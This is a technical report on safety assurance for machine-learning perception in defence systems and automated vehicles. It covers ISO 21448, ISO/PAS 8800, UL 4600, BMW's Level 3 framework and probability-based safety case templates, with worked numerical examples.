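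It recommends evidence beyond average accuracy. Safety engineers should check whether gaps in the data create hazards. Testers should look for regions where small input changes alter the output, and assess worst-case performance separately from the average. They should also examine how an adversary might manipulate the inputs and how the developers prepared the data.

The guidebook also discusses formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish properties of a system. They can supplement physical tests, but they are easier to apply to ordinary software than to machine learning, where their use is still largely a research topic. They are therefore unlikely to be a general replacement for the code analysis at index 1.

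Another option is a runtime monitor, which watches a capable but unpredictable component and switches to a simpler, safer one when necessary. On the truck, the monitor could hand control to a program that stops the truck for any large radar echo. The army would then need evidence that the simple program is safe, that the monitor switches in time, and that the connections between them work. The guidebook treats this as a choice between two systems that are both difficult to test. A monitor is still often a good choice because engineers can review the simple program's code. However, someone lying flat on the road may produce an echo too weak to make that program stop the truck.

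### Adelard's argument templates

A safety case can connect such evidence to a conclusion. In 2021, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues at the British consultancy Adelard, including Khlaaf, published *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, sponsored by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a system with a safety monitor, a component that uses machine learning, and changes over time. An engineer fills in each template with claims about a particular system and the evidence for them.

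The report also includes templates for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. For the truck, the argument might start with the claim that the classifier recognises people well enough throughout its ODD. A defeater could be that the test set includes no examples of people lying down. The engineer would have to answer it with new tests, a narrower ODD or another safeguard.

Some claims would remain hard to support even with a good template. The claim about the whole ODD depends on the test images representing the roads the truck will use, which nobody can fully check in advance. The argument for a monitor assumes that it will detect every dangerous mistake in time, including mistakes nobody has thought of. A template makes these claims explicit so that a reviewer can challenge them, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a similar framework for US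 defence that organises the evidence around explicit claims.

### Which documents bind

The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, advises European defence projects. An annex warns that developers currently build models in test environments isolated from the real world, and describes a ten-step process for establishing that a system is trustworthy.

*Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), a webinar on the US testing guidebook, explains that instructions and manuals set requirements, while guidebooks add detail. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is binding and covers live fire testing and operational testing, which assesses a system under realistic conditions of use. A US program therefore has binding procedures for testing a finished AI system, but mostly advice for testing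 it during development.

| Document | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Binding when a contract requires it | Severity, control category and completed rigour tasks, or formal acceptance of the risk |
| JSP 936 Part 1 | Binding on ministry staff where it uses "must"; suppliers come under it through contracts | Hazard analysis, data requirements, independent verification data, tests inside and outside the ODD |
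| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Binding within the department | Operational and live fire tests |
| US testing guidebook | Advice | Data quality, worst-case performance, sensitivity to small changes, tests with human users |
| European white paper | Advice | Results of a ten-step trustworthiness process |

None of the last four replaces a safety standard. JSP 936, for example, requires teams to show compliance with the UK's existing system and software safety standards where appropriate. Teams still need this evidence even if a system scores highly on the AI Readiness Levels designed for national security.

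### From policy to practice

There is little public evidence of how far projects follow these documents. In a note at the front of JSP 936, the ministry says the document is in many ways an "ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. It says organisations that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will do so. The second part of JSP 936, which contains guidance, was not publicly available in July 2025, according to a resource page produced with Dstl. The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon says indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to provide evidence.

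*Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is the Ministry of Defence's own account of its progress. UK Defence Journal reports that each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance with its ethical principles. These appointments are necessary because somebody has to be accountable for the decisions that JSP 936 leaves to judgement, but they do not show that a particular classifier was tested well. An independent audit could be more informative if it sampled fielded systems and counted how many had separate verification data, results for conditions outside the ODD, and a recorded decision on every unmet requirement.

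## What does ISO 21448 (SOTIF) cover, and where does it fall short for learned behaviour?

ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers harm from a road vehicle when no part has broken and the software runs as written. This suits a neural network, which usually fails by producing a wrong output rather than by breaking down. But engineers who follow the standard still have to work out how to find a network's weaknesses, describe the conditions that expose them, and judge how many they have missed.

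### A crash with nothing broken

The car industry's older standard, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A team identifies hazards for the whole vehicle and rates each one for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (how easily the driver or other people can prevent the harm). A table converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Low-risk combinations are rated QM (quality management), which means the company's ordinary quality process is enough. The higher the ASIL, the more rigorously engineers must guard against random hardware failures and systematic faults.

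This process starts from the assumption that the intended function is safe. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of potholes. If nobody has specified that the car should slow down for potholes, driving into one at full speed is not a malfunction, and the team derives no safety requirement for it.

Similarly, a neural network used for perception can fail to detect a stopped trailer even when the camera is intact and the processor runs correct code. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the current form of ISO 21448, lists typical causes of such failures. A system may be unable to perceive its surroundings correctly, cope badly with variations in sensor input or weather, or make a decision that people don't expect. All three are particularly relevant to machine learning.

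Like the underwater detector's misses, the overlooked trailer is a systematic failure. ISO accepts that one could interpret such shortcomings as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because they need different measures. Under ISO 26262, engineers correct every fault they identify, which Werling and colleagues find unworkable for perception. Engineers might require a car to detect every pedestrian within 50 m and locate each one to within a metre, but intensive testing will always find cases where the car fails to do so.

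### From low sun to a collision

Suppose a car with automatic speed control is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards an empty flatbed trailer stopped in its lane. The sun is low behind the trailer. The table shows how the chain of causes in ISO 21448 applies to this case.

| Link | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A condition of the scenario that activates a weakness | Low sun behind an empty trailer |
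| Functional insufficiency | A shortfall of specification or performance | The network is poor at detecting low, flat vehicles against a bright background |
| Output error | A wrong result from the component | No box around the trailer in a long run of images |
| Hazardous behaviour | What the vehicle wrongly does | The car does not brake |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A possible collision |
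| Hazardous event | The behaviour in a situation where it can do harm | The car does not brake while the trailer blocks its lane |

Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on whether the driver reacts in time. A driver looking at a phone makes harm more likely, and the standard covers such misuse if the car maker could reasonably have foreseen it.

The insufficiency can also lie in the specification. If engineers had required the network to detect vehicles only within 12 m, it could meet the requirement and the car would still hit the trailer. Even braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 15² / (2 × 8) ≈ 14 m to stop.

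The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) set out in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality for Automated Driving Systems*. The examples below are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a stopped car in daylight, which the network detects | Area 2: the empty trailer in low sun, after engineers have recorded a miss |
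| Unknown | Area 4: a carnival float that nobody thought of, which the network happens to detect | Area 3: a polished tanker that reflects the road, which nobody thought of and the network misses |

Engineers try to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. They search for unknown hazards with simulations, long test drives and reports from cars in use. When they find one, they can improve the system, restrict where it can be used or make it hand control back to the driver, and then test the result.

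Progress is easier to lose with a learned component. Retraining the network on empty trailers may move them from area 2 to area 1, but it may also move another scenario into area 3, where it stays until the engineers repeat their earlier tests.

### What the standard offers for machine learning

ISO assigns functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448 in its overview of which standard deals with which cause. The 2022 edition extended the scope to all levels of driving automation and added a clause on what companies must do once cars are in use. A car maker therefore can't argue that a neural network's mistakes fall outside every safety standard.

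ISO 21448 gives less guidance specific to learned components. The clause on finding insufficiencies has separate headings for planning algorithms, for sensors and actuators, and for misuse, but none for machine learning. Annex D covers the analysis of offline training (training before release), and Torc designed its process FMEA partly to carry out that analysis. The annex is informative, so it contains guidance but no requirements.

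### Working backwards from the vehicle

Under ISO 21448, engineers are supposed to examine the system's architecture for insufficiencies. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, object that the standard gives no concrete method for this. They also find its chain of causes too coarse for perception, because missing an object in one image usually does no harm, but missing it in image after image can cause a crash.

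The STEAM model therefore adds sequences of errors over time to the chain, and the MoSAFE method identifies which sequences are dangerous. Engineers build a simple model of the car and the road, interrupt the braking in the model, and calculate whether the car crashes. They then work backwards through the software to find which errors would cause that interruption.

In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches a stopped vehicle 117.5 m ahead. It should brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 m short. If something interrupts the braking, the car can later brake at up to 8 m/s² to compensate. The table shows the worst result for each total length of interruption, using the severity classes of ISO 26262.

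| Total time without braking | Highest impact speed | Worst severity |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0, no injuries |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1, light or moderate injuries |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2, severe injuries that people will probably survive |
| More than 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3, life-threatening injuries that people may not survive |

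The timing of an interruption matters as well as its length. Two interruptions totalling about 4 seconds led to a crash at 6 m/s, but so did a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment. The method assumes the worst timing, so engineers don't have to examine every possible pattern of interruptions.

The next step back is the tracker, an ordinary program that keeps an object on record for a while after the network stops detecting it. In the driving software that Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested, the tracker could keep an object on record through nine missed images. Their model predicted that the car could safely miss the stopped vehicle in 16 successive images. They then ran the real software in a detailed simulator and deleted detections at the worst moment, with 100 runs for each number of successive missed images. The car never crashed with 23 missed images, crashed in 17 per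 cent of runs with 24, and crashed every time with 27.

The prediction was conservative, mainly because the car in the model accelerates as hard as it can whenever it isn't braking. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use the simulation to derive a requirement for the network, which must limit the probability of 24 or more misses in the 56 images of an approach. Engineers can estimate this probability from real image sequences, so the estimate fully accounts for clustered misses. Pai's formula for a miss rate per image relied on the assumption that misses were independent.

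However, a limit of 24 removes the safety margin in the model. With 23 missed images, 100 runs without a collision only bound the probability of a collision below about 3 per cent. A cautious team would base its requirement on 17 or more misses instead.

MoSAFE fills the gap in method well for the software around a neural network, but it doesn't cover the network itself, because engineers can't inspect the network's logic in the same way. It also doesn't suit driving systems made up mainly of neural networks, because their parts exchange signals that people can't interpret, so engineers can't specify which sequences of signals would be dangerous. To use the method, a company has to choose a design in which the network outputs signals people can interpret, such as the distance to an obstacle.

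### Conditions nobody can describe

Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that engineers can describe all the triggering conditions for a neural network. A condition such as "low sun behind an empty trailer" is easy to list, but a network may also miss an object because of what surrounds it, noise in the image, or a general appearance of the scene that nobody can put into words. To prove that the sun caused a miss, engineers might need a second image in which only the sun had changed, and they often can't get one.

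Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that engineers can show a system is safe without knowing these causes. Engineers would divide driving conditions into categories, using existing catalogues of roads, objects and weather, and measure how often dangerous error sequences occur in each one. They would then weight the results by how often each category occurs on the road to get the overall risk. Known triggering conditions would still help them choose the categories.

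This works in principle, because a low failure rate is evidence of safety even if no one can explain the remaining failures. But it takes a lot of data. Five types of vehicle, four kinds of weather and five kinds of light make 100 categories. To show that dangerous sequences occur in at most one approach in 1,000 in each category, the team needs about 3,000 approaches without one per category, or 300,000 in total. And if the rate is too high, engineers who don't know the cause can't tell which images to collect for retraining.

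Werling and colleagues replace triggering conditions with "influence factors", which can have a gradual effect, such as shortening the distance at which a sensor detects an obstacle. Engineers list possible factors and test them in planned experiments. In one example, the four factors are the position and angle of a stopped vehicle, the speed of the approaching car, and rain. Changing one factor at a time over 100 runs showed the effects of position and speed. Running all 16 combinations six times each, for 96 runs, also showed that the angle matters, especially at high speed.

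Werling and colleagues generated the data from a formula they had chosen, so the example demonstrates the better experimental design but not how real sensors behave. The experiments also cover only factors that somebody has listed. In another example, the listed factors explained about 48 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of detection distance, and the rest went into the risk calculation as random noise. This is a reasonable way to include conditions nobody can describe, as long as they don't affect several sensors at once. If they do, treating each sensor's noise as independent makes the system look safer than it is.

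### How much of the unknown remains

ISO 21448 has a clause on evaluating the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, but there is no way to count scenarios that nobody has thought of. Werling and colleagues know of no hazard identification method that can be called complete. Czarnecki and Kuwajima include an allowance for overlooked scenarios in their safety case and suggest estimating it from scenario catalogues, but these may omit the same scenarios.

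Research on the standard has not closed this gap. Patel and colleagues reviewed 51 papers published between 2018 and 2023 and collected the limitations reported in them. Several methods had been tried on only one function or a simplified model, and some depended on expert judgement. Another limitation was an accident database that covers only Germany.

Engineers can instead measure the harm that known and unknown scenarios cause together. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its system causes fewer than 1.5 severe-injury accidents per 10 million hours, a car maker would have to drive its test cars for about 20 million hours without such an accident. That would take a single car nearly 2,300 years of nonstop driving.

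Engineers can estimate how often new kinds of scenario will turn up using a statistical method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. They divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the hours of testing. If 30 kinds of hazardous scenario each occurred once in 10,000 hours, engineers should expect about three new kinds in the next 1,000 hours. They could keep testing until the estimated rate was low. But the estimate applies only to roads like those in the test, and a single undiscovered scenario could still be deadly.

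### A hazard with a QM rating

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, which engineers at Qualcomm published in February 2026, uses one worked case to argue that a component with a QM rating can cause a SOTIF hazard, contrary to what some engineers assume. The case is a Level 2 system that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on approved roads but still requires them to supervise the car. A perception network helps determine whether the car is on such a road.

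In this case, the car is on a road that runs close to a motorway and looks like one. The system misidentifies the road as the motorway and offers hands-off driving, which the driver accepts. The car then follows a miscalculated path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or object.

The engineers rate this hazard at 2 for severity, exposure and controllability, which gives QM under ISO 26262. An exposure rating of 3 would have made it ASIL A. ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk for any hazard with severity and controllability above zero, whatever its exposure rating. This hazard therefore needs more analysis under ISO 21448, although ISO 26262 requires none.

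The argument is correct, but it exposes a misunderstanding among engineers more than a gap in ISO 21448. The paper has no data on how common the misunderstanding is. It also assumes, without measurement, that the remaining risk in its example is too high.

### ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024, ISO published the specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It covers safety requirements, data, testing, safety analysis and operation, and complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 without replacing either.

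The part on data is the most useful addition for learned components. It describes a life cycle for data sets, with requirements, design, verification, maintenance and a separate safety analysis. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* explains that engineers must be able to trace each AI safety requirement to data requirements and back. JSP 936 takes a similar approach for defence systems.

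Engineers also derive requirements from AI safety properties, such as robustness, fairness and reliability. The Qualcomm paper does this for the network that recognises approved roads. For robustness, the network must lose less than 1 per cent of its accuracy when the satellite position is wrong by 5 m. For fairness, its accuracy may vary by no more than 2 per cent between urban, suburban and rural areas. For reliability, at least 99 per cent of its classifications must be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.

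The two reliability figures, 99 per cent accuracy and at most one error in ten hours, are inconsistent. The network must also update its confidence score at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each update counts as a classification, 99 per cent accuracy allows 1,800 errors in that time, and allowing only one error requires about 99.9994 per cent. The figures are only examples, but a team could specify every property in this way and still not know how good its network has to be.

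For the safety analysis, the paper lists familiar methods, including FMEA, HAZOP and STPA, but using them under a new specification doesn't make them better at explaining a network's mistakes. Werling and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into a performance target for the AI component. ISO 21448 calls for this translation but is vague about how to do it. Werling and colleagues also criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for recommending the same development methods at every integrity level, so the methods are the same for a network that could kill somebody and one that could only cause a minor injury.

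### BMW's target for a Level 3 system

BMW had to make this translation for its first Level 3 system, the Personal Pilot L3, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3, the car drives itself within set limits, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. Werling of BMW and three co-authors from two engineering firms and the Technical University of Munich describe the safety framework behind the system's development and approval. The numbers in their examples are illustrative, not BMW's actual results.

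An attentive driver makes approval much easier. In a Level 2 lane-keeping system, a simple limit on the steering prevents violent swerves, and the driver can correct a gentle drift. One lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours might then be acceptable, and a company can demonstrate that rate with road tests. At Level 3, the driver may not be watching the road, so the car's safety depends much more on its perception.

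The target is a positive risk balance, meaning that the system causes fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do, by some margin. If, for example, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours in similar traffic, the limit for severe or fatal injuries is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, before subtracting the margin. Werling and colleagues exclude collisions that other road users cause and the system can't prevent, so the comparison is fair only if the figures for human drivers exclude them too.

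The team divides this allowance among the hazardous scenarios. In the example, the estimated risk of severe injury from a tree falling between the car and the vehicle in front is only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or 0.4 per cent of the limit, so the team accepts it without adding a safeguard.

A more difficult scenario is a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane, which the car meets once every 50 hours. If the car doesn't react, it always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. If the team allows one death in a billion hours for this scenario, the permitted probability of failing to react is

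p = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one failure in two million encounters. BMW could not stage enough encounters on a test track to demonstrate this directly.

### Three sensors and a vote

The framework addresses this with redundancy. In a simplified version of the design, a camera, a radar and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) each have their own neural network, trained on separate data. The car brakes if at least two of the three detect the obstacle.

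Suppose that engineers stage 1,000 encounters, in which the sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. The framework estimates each sensor's failure probability as (misses + 1) / (trials + 2), which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same obstacle is

P ≈ p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Engineers would need about 100,000 failure-free encounters to reach the same estimate by testing the whole system, so testing the sensors separately cuts the work by a factor of 100. The estimate is still about 22 times the permitted probability for the blocked lane, and it is an average, not an upper limit.

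The saving also depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, a shared cause makes two sensors miss the obstacle together. The probability of failure then rises about tenfold, from 0.000011 to 0.00011. In 1,000 staged encounters, the engineers would have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing such a case. Werling and colleagues point out that radar and lidar can both struggle to separate stationary objects from the background. They recommend including shared causes in the calculation, but engineers can include only those they have identified or can detect in the data.

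### From simulation to release

Counting hits and misses does not distinguish a late detection from no detection. The team therefore models how far away each sensor detects an obstacle under different conditions, based on data that the developers did not use to build the system. It then simulates many encounters with randomly chosen speeds, positions and errors, and calculates for each one whether the car crashes, at what speed, and how likely an injury is.

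In the example, 100,000 simulated encounters with the partly blocked lane give a severe or fatal injury risk of 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than seven times the limit for all scenarios combined. The engineers then compare the inputs and find that the car's speed contributes far more to the risk than the accuracy of its braking.

In this example, the engineers reject a lower top speed because drivers could then use the system much less often. Vehicles usually stick out into the lane when the next lane is congested, so the engineers instead limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. This brings the risk within the acceptable limit without improving the network.

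The case for releasing the system addresses each source of risk separately. Development under ISO 26262 has to keep hardware and software faults rare enough. The simulations have to show that the remaining perception and control errors, summed over all the scenarios, stay within the target. Monitoring customers' cars then has to catch scenarios the team overlooked. For example, staff can investigate every automatic safety stop and switch the system off on a stretch of road where such stops become frequent. UL 4600 covers safety cases of this kind in more detail.

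Werling and colleagues report that the system is operating within expected norms, but they publish no hours driven, accident counts or measured error rates, so outsiders can't use their account to check how safe the system is. The account is good evidence that a company can get regulatory approval for a system with learned perception without explaining every mistake its networks make.

Under the framework, engineers treat a learned component much like any other imperfect sensor. They follow ISO/PAS 8800 when they develop it, then measure its errors and design the car to tolerate them. The narrow operating conditions make this much easier, since a motorway traffic jam has no oncoming traffic and few pedestrians, and the car moves slowly. In a city, the team would have to identify many more scenarios, stage encounters for the dangerous ones, and look for shared causes of failure in each.

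## What does UL 4600 require of machine learning, and what can it not establish?

UL 4600 requires the developer of an autonomous vehicle to explain in a safety case why the vehicle is acceptably safe without a human driver. For machine learning, the developer has to justify the data, the tests and the model's tolerance of varied inputs. The standard sets no minimum score for a model, so conformance alone can't establish that a pedestrian detector, for example, is good enough.

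### An argument instead of a test

UL 4600 regulates the developer's safety case. It contains no pass-or-fail test that every product must take, unlike a bicycle helmet standard, which specifies how far to drop the helmet and how much shock may reach the head. "We're not standardizing the product," said Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, the standard's lead technical contributor, in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

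Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, then lists "prompt elements", which are conditions, risks and pitfalls for the developer to consider. The prompts have four grades, from mandatory to recommended. Examples of prompts include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre marks on a freshly paved black road. Developers can skip prompts that don't matter for their vehicle, but the lists are not exhaustive, so UL (2023) expects developers to add their own.

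A developer can also exclude a difficult condition from the operational design domain (ODD), but must then argue that the exclusion is safe. In one of UL's examples, the developer of a vehicle that isn't meant to drive in snow must still argue that the vehicle can stop in its lane if snow falls unexpectedly, and that this will happen rarely enough for the risk to be acceptable. The rule is useful for learned components because a company whose detector fails in snow can't solve the problem just by excluding snow from the ODD.

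Conformance requires two assessments. Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that experts from the development team assess the technical substance, while an independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable.

### Three editions

The first edition of UL 4600 came out on 1 April 2020. The second, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised requirements including those for safety cases, sensors and object tracking. The third, from March 2023, added examples for driverless trucks, according to *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) by UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), the non-profit that publishes the standard.

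UL originally expected to update the standard about once a year, but in June 2026 the American National Standards Institute's online store still listed the 2023 edition as the most recent. A new edition may be coming. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced that the committee would meet on 23 April 2026 to discuss proposals, including an annex with an example safety case. Such an example would show developers how much evidence the committee expects, which is hard to tell from a list of topics.

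### The machine learning clauses

Section 8 of the standard covers the functions that let a vehicle drive itself, from sensing and perception to planning and control. Under its perception clauses, a developer who claims that perception works acceptably must report at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined the draft the committee voted on. The draft didn't prescribe how to run the tests.

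Section 8.5 of UL 4600, on machine learning, requires acceptable training and validation data, robustness to variation in the data, and verification that follows best practice.

UL's statement of scope explicitly covers the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased training sets. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, from the consultancy Adelard, suggests marking groups of edge cases with the hazard they relate to, so that a reviewer can trace them. It also suggests not using these marks in training.

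Robustness means that small differences in the input shouldn't cause dangerous differences in the output. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) mentions detectors that miss objects because of slight haze or poor focus. A developer could test for this by repeating each scene with different amounts of haze and blur. Changing only the positions of the cars would not reveal that a detector relied too heavily on how pedestrians looked in the original test. Koopman, Kane and Black also warn that a vehicle can pass a test by luck, for instance if its route avoids a pedestrian it never detected.

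The requirement for best practice is the least specific. A team might follow AMLAS or Torc's process FMEA, and an assessor can check that the team carried out the steps, but a good process doesn't guarantee a good model. In a 2020 post, Koopman and Wagner conceded that nobody knows how to prove that technology based on machine learning will be safe. Wagner was then chief executive of Edge Case Research, which helped develop UL 4600.

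### A claim about pedestrians

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle at up to 30 km/h in a city district, by day and at night. A neural network finds pedestrians in the camera images. For the clause on data, the company claims that "the validation data are good enough to show how well the detector finds pedestrians throughout the ODD." The table shows an invented argument for this claim.

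| Argument | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover the pedestrians and conditions in the ODD | 40,000 images of pedestrians, counted by age, clothing, light and weather | Only 24 show wheelchair users at night |
| The labels are correct | Two people agree on 99 per cent of a sample of boxes | Both may overlook someone half hidden by a van |
| The test is independent of the training | The validation images come from other streets | Both sets come from the same city and summer |
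| The categories include everything that affects the detector | Engineers and road safety experts reviewed them | The detector may depend on something nobody listed |

If the detector finds the wheelchair user in all 24 images, and the images are independent, the 95 per cent upper limit on its miss rate for wheelchair users at night is about 12 per cent. If the images show only three people, and the result depends entirely on the person, the limit is 63 per cent. The total of 40,000 images doesn't lower either limit, because most of them show people walking.

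More images could fix this, but the problem in the last row is harder to fix. Koopman, Kane and Black describe a hypothetical system that has learned to predict from shirt colour whether someone will step into the road, because of an accidental pattern in the training data. Test planners who don't know about the pattern have no reason to vary shirt colour. They could believe they had covered every case, since their categories reflect how people see the world.

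The written argument is still useful because a specialist who reads it can find the 24 images and object, whereas a report of 98 per cent accuracy would have left them out. But an auditor checking for completeness and traceability would probably not object, because each part of the argument is linked to evidence.

### Who decides what is safe

UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk either. It defines "safe" as having an acceptable level of risk after mitigation, with "acceptable" defined by the safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this lets the creator of the safety case define "safe". Two companies could therefore conform with very different levels of risk. The standard highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle. Without that total, a company might accept 200 hazards because each causes only one death in a billion hours,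 even though together they would cause one in five million.

The assessor must be independent of the work but may be an employee of the developer. Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm, though the standard doesn't require it. An employee may know the system better than an outsider, but is also more exposed to pressure before a launch. This problem is worse here because the people best placed to question the 24 images are on the team that built the detector.

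A developer doesn't have to publish its safety case or announce that it conforms to UL 4600. The assessor's report states how far the developer has met the requirements but doesn't disclose the contents of the safety case. UL deliberately omits pass/fail criteria and acceptable risk levels, and lists both omissions among the limits of the standard's scope. It also calls the requirements necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case.

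### The dispute over pass marks

Koopman objects to the obvious remedy, a minimum score for every pedestrian detector, because a score means little unless you know the rest of the vehicle. The same objection applies to the underwater detector and its sonar. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), he and Aaron Kane answer "Well, it depends" when they ask whether a hypothetical camera that misses 1 per cent of objects is good enough.

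Suppose a shuttle with this camera also has a lidar, which detects 99 of every 100 pedestrians the camera misses. The shuttle then misses one pedestrian in 10,000, while a second shuttle with the same camera and no lidar misses one in 100. A pass mark of 1 per cent for the camera would treat the two cameras alike, and a mark strict enough for the second shuttle could force the company behind the first to spend money on its camera that it could better spend elsewhere.

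UL 4600 expects developers to set their own thresholds. Koopman and Kane define a safety performance indicator as a measurement and a threshold linked to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument. The first company might claim that its lidar detects at least 99 per cent of the pedestrians that the camera misses, and check this during operation.

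Koopman and Widen also oppose relying on a single number for the whole vehicle. They agree that autonomous vehicles should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but want them to meet other criteria, such as not shifting risk onto vulnerable groups and not driving negligently. A shuttle that halved total injuries but hit wheelchair users twice as often as human drivers do would fail the criterion on shifting risk, even though it reduced net harm.

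These are good reasons not to impose one accuracy figure on every product, but they don't rule out other fixed rules. A standard could require every developer to state its threshold, show how it follows from the vehicle's risk target, and demonstrate with 95 per cent confidence that the product meets it for each important group of pedestrians. UL also expects future standards for particular products to adapt UL 4600. One for low-speed shuttles could reasonably include numerical requirements, because those vehicles have more in common with one another.

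Developers would still need a way to derive a threshold for the model from the vehicle's risk target. UL Solutions, a commercial company separate from ULSE, calls this "still an open question".

### The missing link

Safety cases have often not shown how a component's performance affects the safety of the whole vehicle. Salay and colleagues point to two sample claims in the Adelard templates. One is that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of images. The templates do not show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

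Salay and colleagues' own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), fills this gap with a chain of probabilities. Engineers start with a limit on crashes caused by perception errors and divide it among hazardous scenarios. For each scenario, they calculate

risk = P(scenario) × P(dangerous errors | scenario) × P(crash | dangerous errors)

They then split the middle term by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowding, and work out how often the detector may make the relevant error in a single image. An error counts only if it can contribute to the crash.

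Salay and colleagues' case study considers a stopped car ahead and uses PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data. The test data came from summer daytime driving in clear weather in a small German city. The approaching car travels at up to 40 km/h and receives ten frames of lidar data a second. Using calculation and simulation, they found that five or more frames without braking could cause a crash in the worst case. The tracking software keeps track of the stopped car through nine missed frames, so for a crash to happen, the detector has to miss it in at least 14 of the 55 frames in the longest approach. Co-authors Czarnecki and Kuwajima later developed this kind of reasoning into MoSAFE.

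Salay and colleagues measured the miss rate separately for crowded scenes (more than ten objects within 40 m) and for all other scenes. They added a margin for sampling error at 99 per cent confidence.

| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
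| Largest share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the risk | 0.0000112 | 0.0000886 |

The contributions add up to about 0.0001, or one dangerous approach in 10,000. Salay and colleagues assume that the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 m, which gives a probability of 0.0022 per frame, and that every dangerous approach ends in a crash. The result is

0.0022 × 0.0000998 × 1 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁷

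The limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ is a probability per frame, and there are 36,000 frames in an hour. At 40 km/h, the car would meet 80 stopped vehicles an hour, so the limit allows about one crash every 125 hours. The true rate could be much lower, because the assumptions about stopped vehicles and crashes are deliberately pessimistic. Still, a safety case that quoted only the per-frame figure could badly mislead a reader, because the number looks tiny.

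Crowded scenes account for almost nine-tenths of the total because their sample is small, even though the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them. If the company tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same miss rate, the margin would shrink and the total would fall by nearly 90 per cent without any change to the detector. The template is useful here because it shows the company which data to collect next.

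The small sample also makes the margin unreliable. The detector missed only three cars in the 67 frames, and the approximation behind the 11 per cent works poorly with so few misses. An exact calculation gives about 15 per cent, which raises the probability of 14 misses in a crowded scene from 0.2 to about 3.6 per cent. The overall limit then rises by a factor of about 16, to about one crash every eight hours, even though each step in the argument still follows from the one before.

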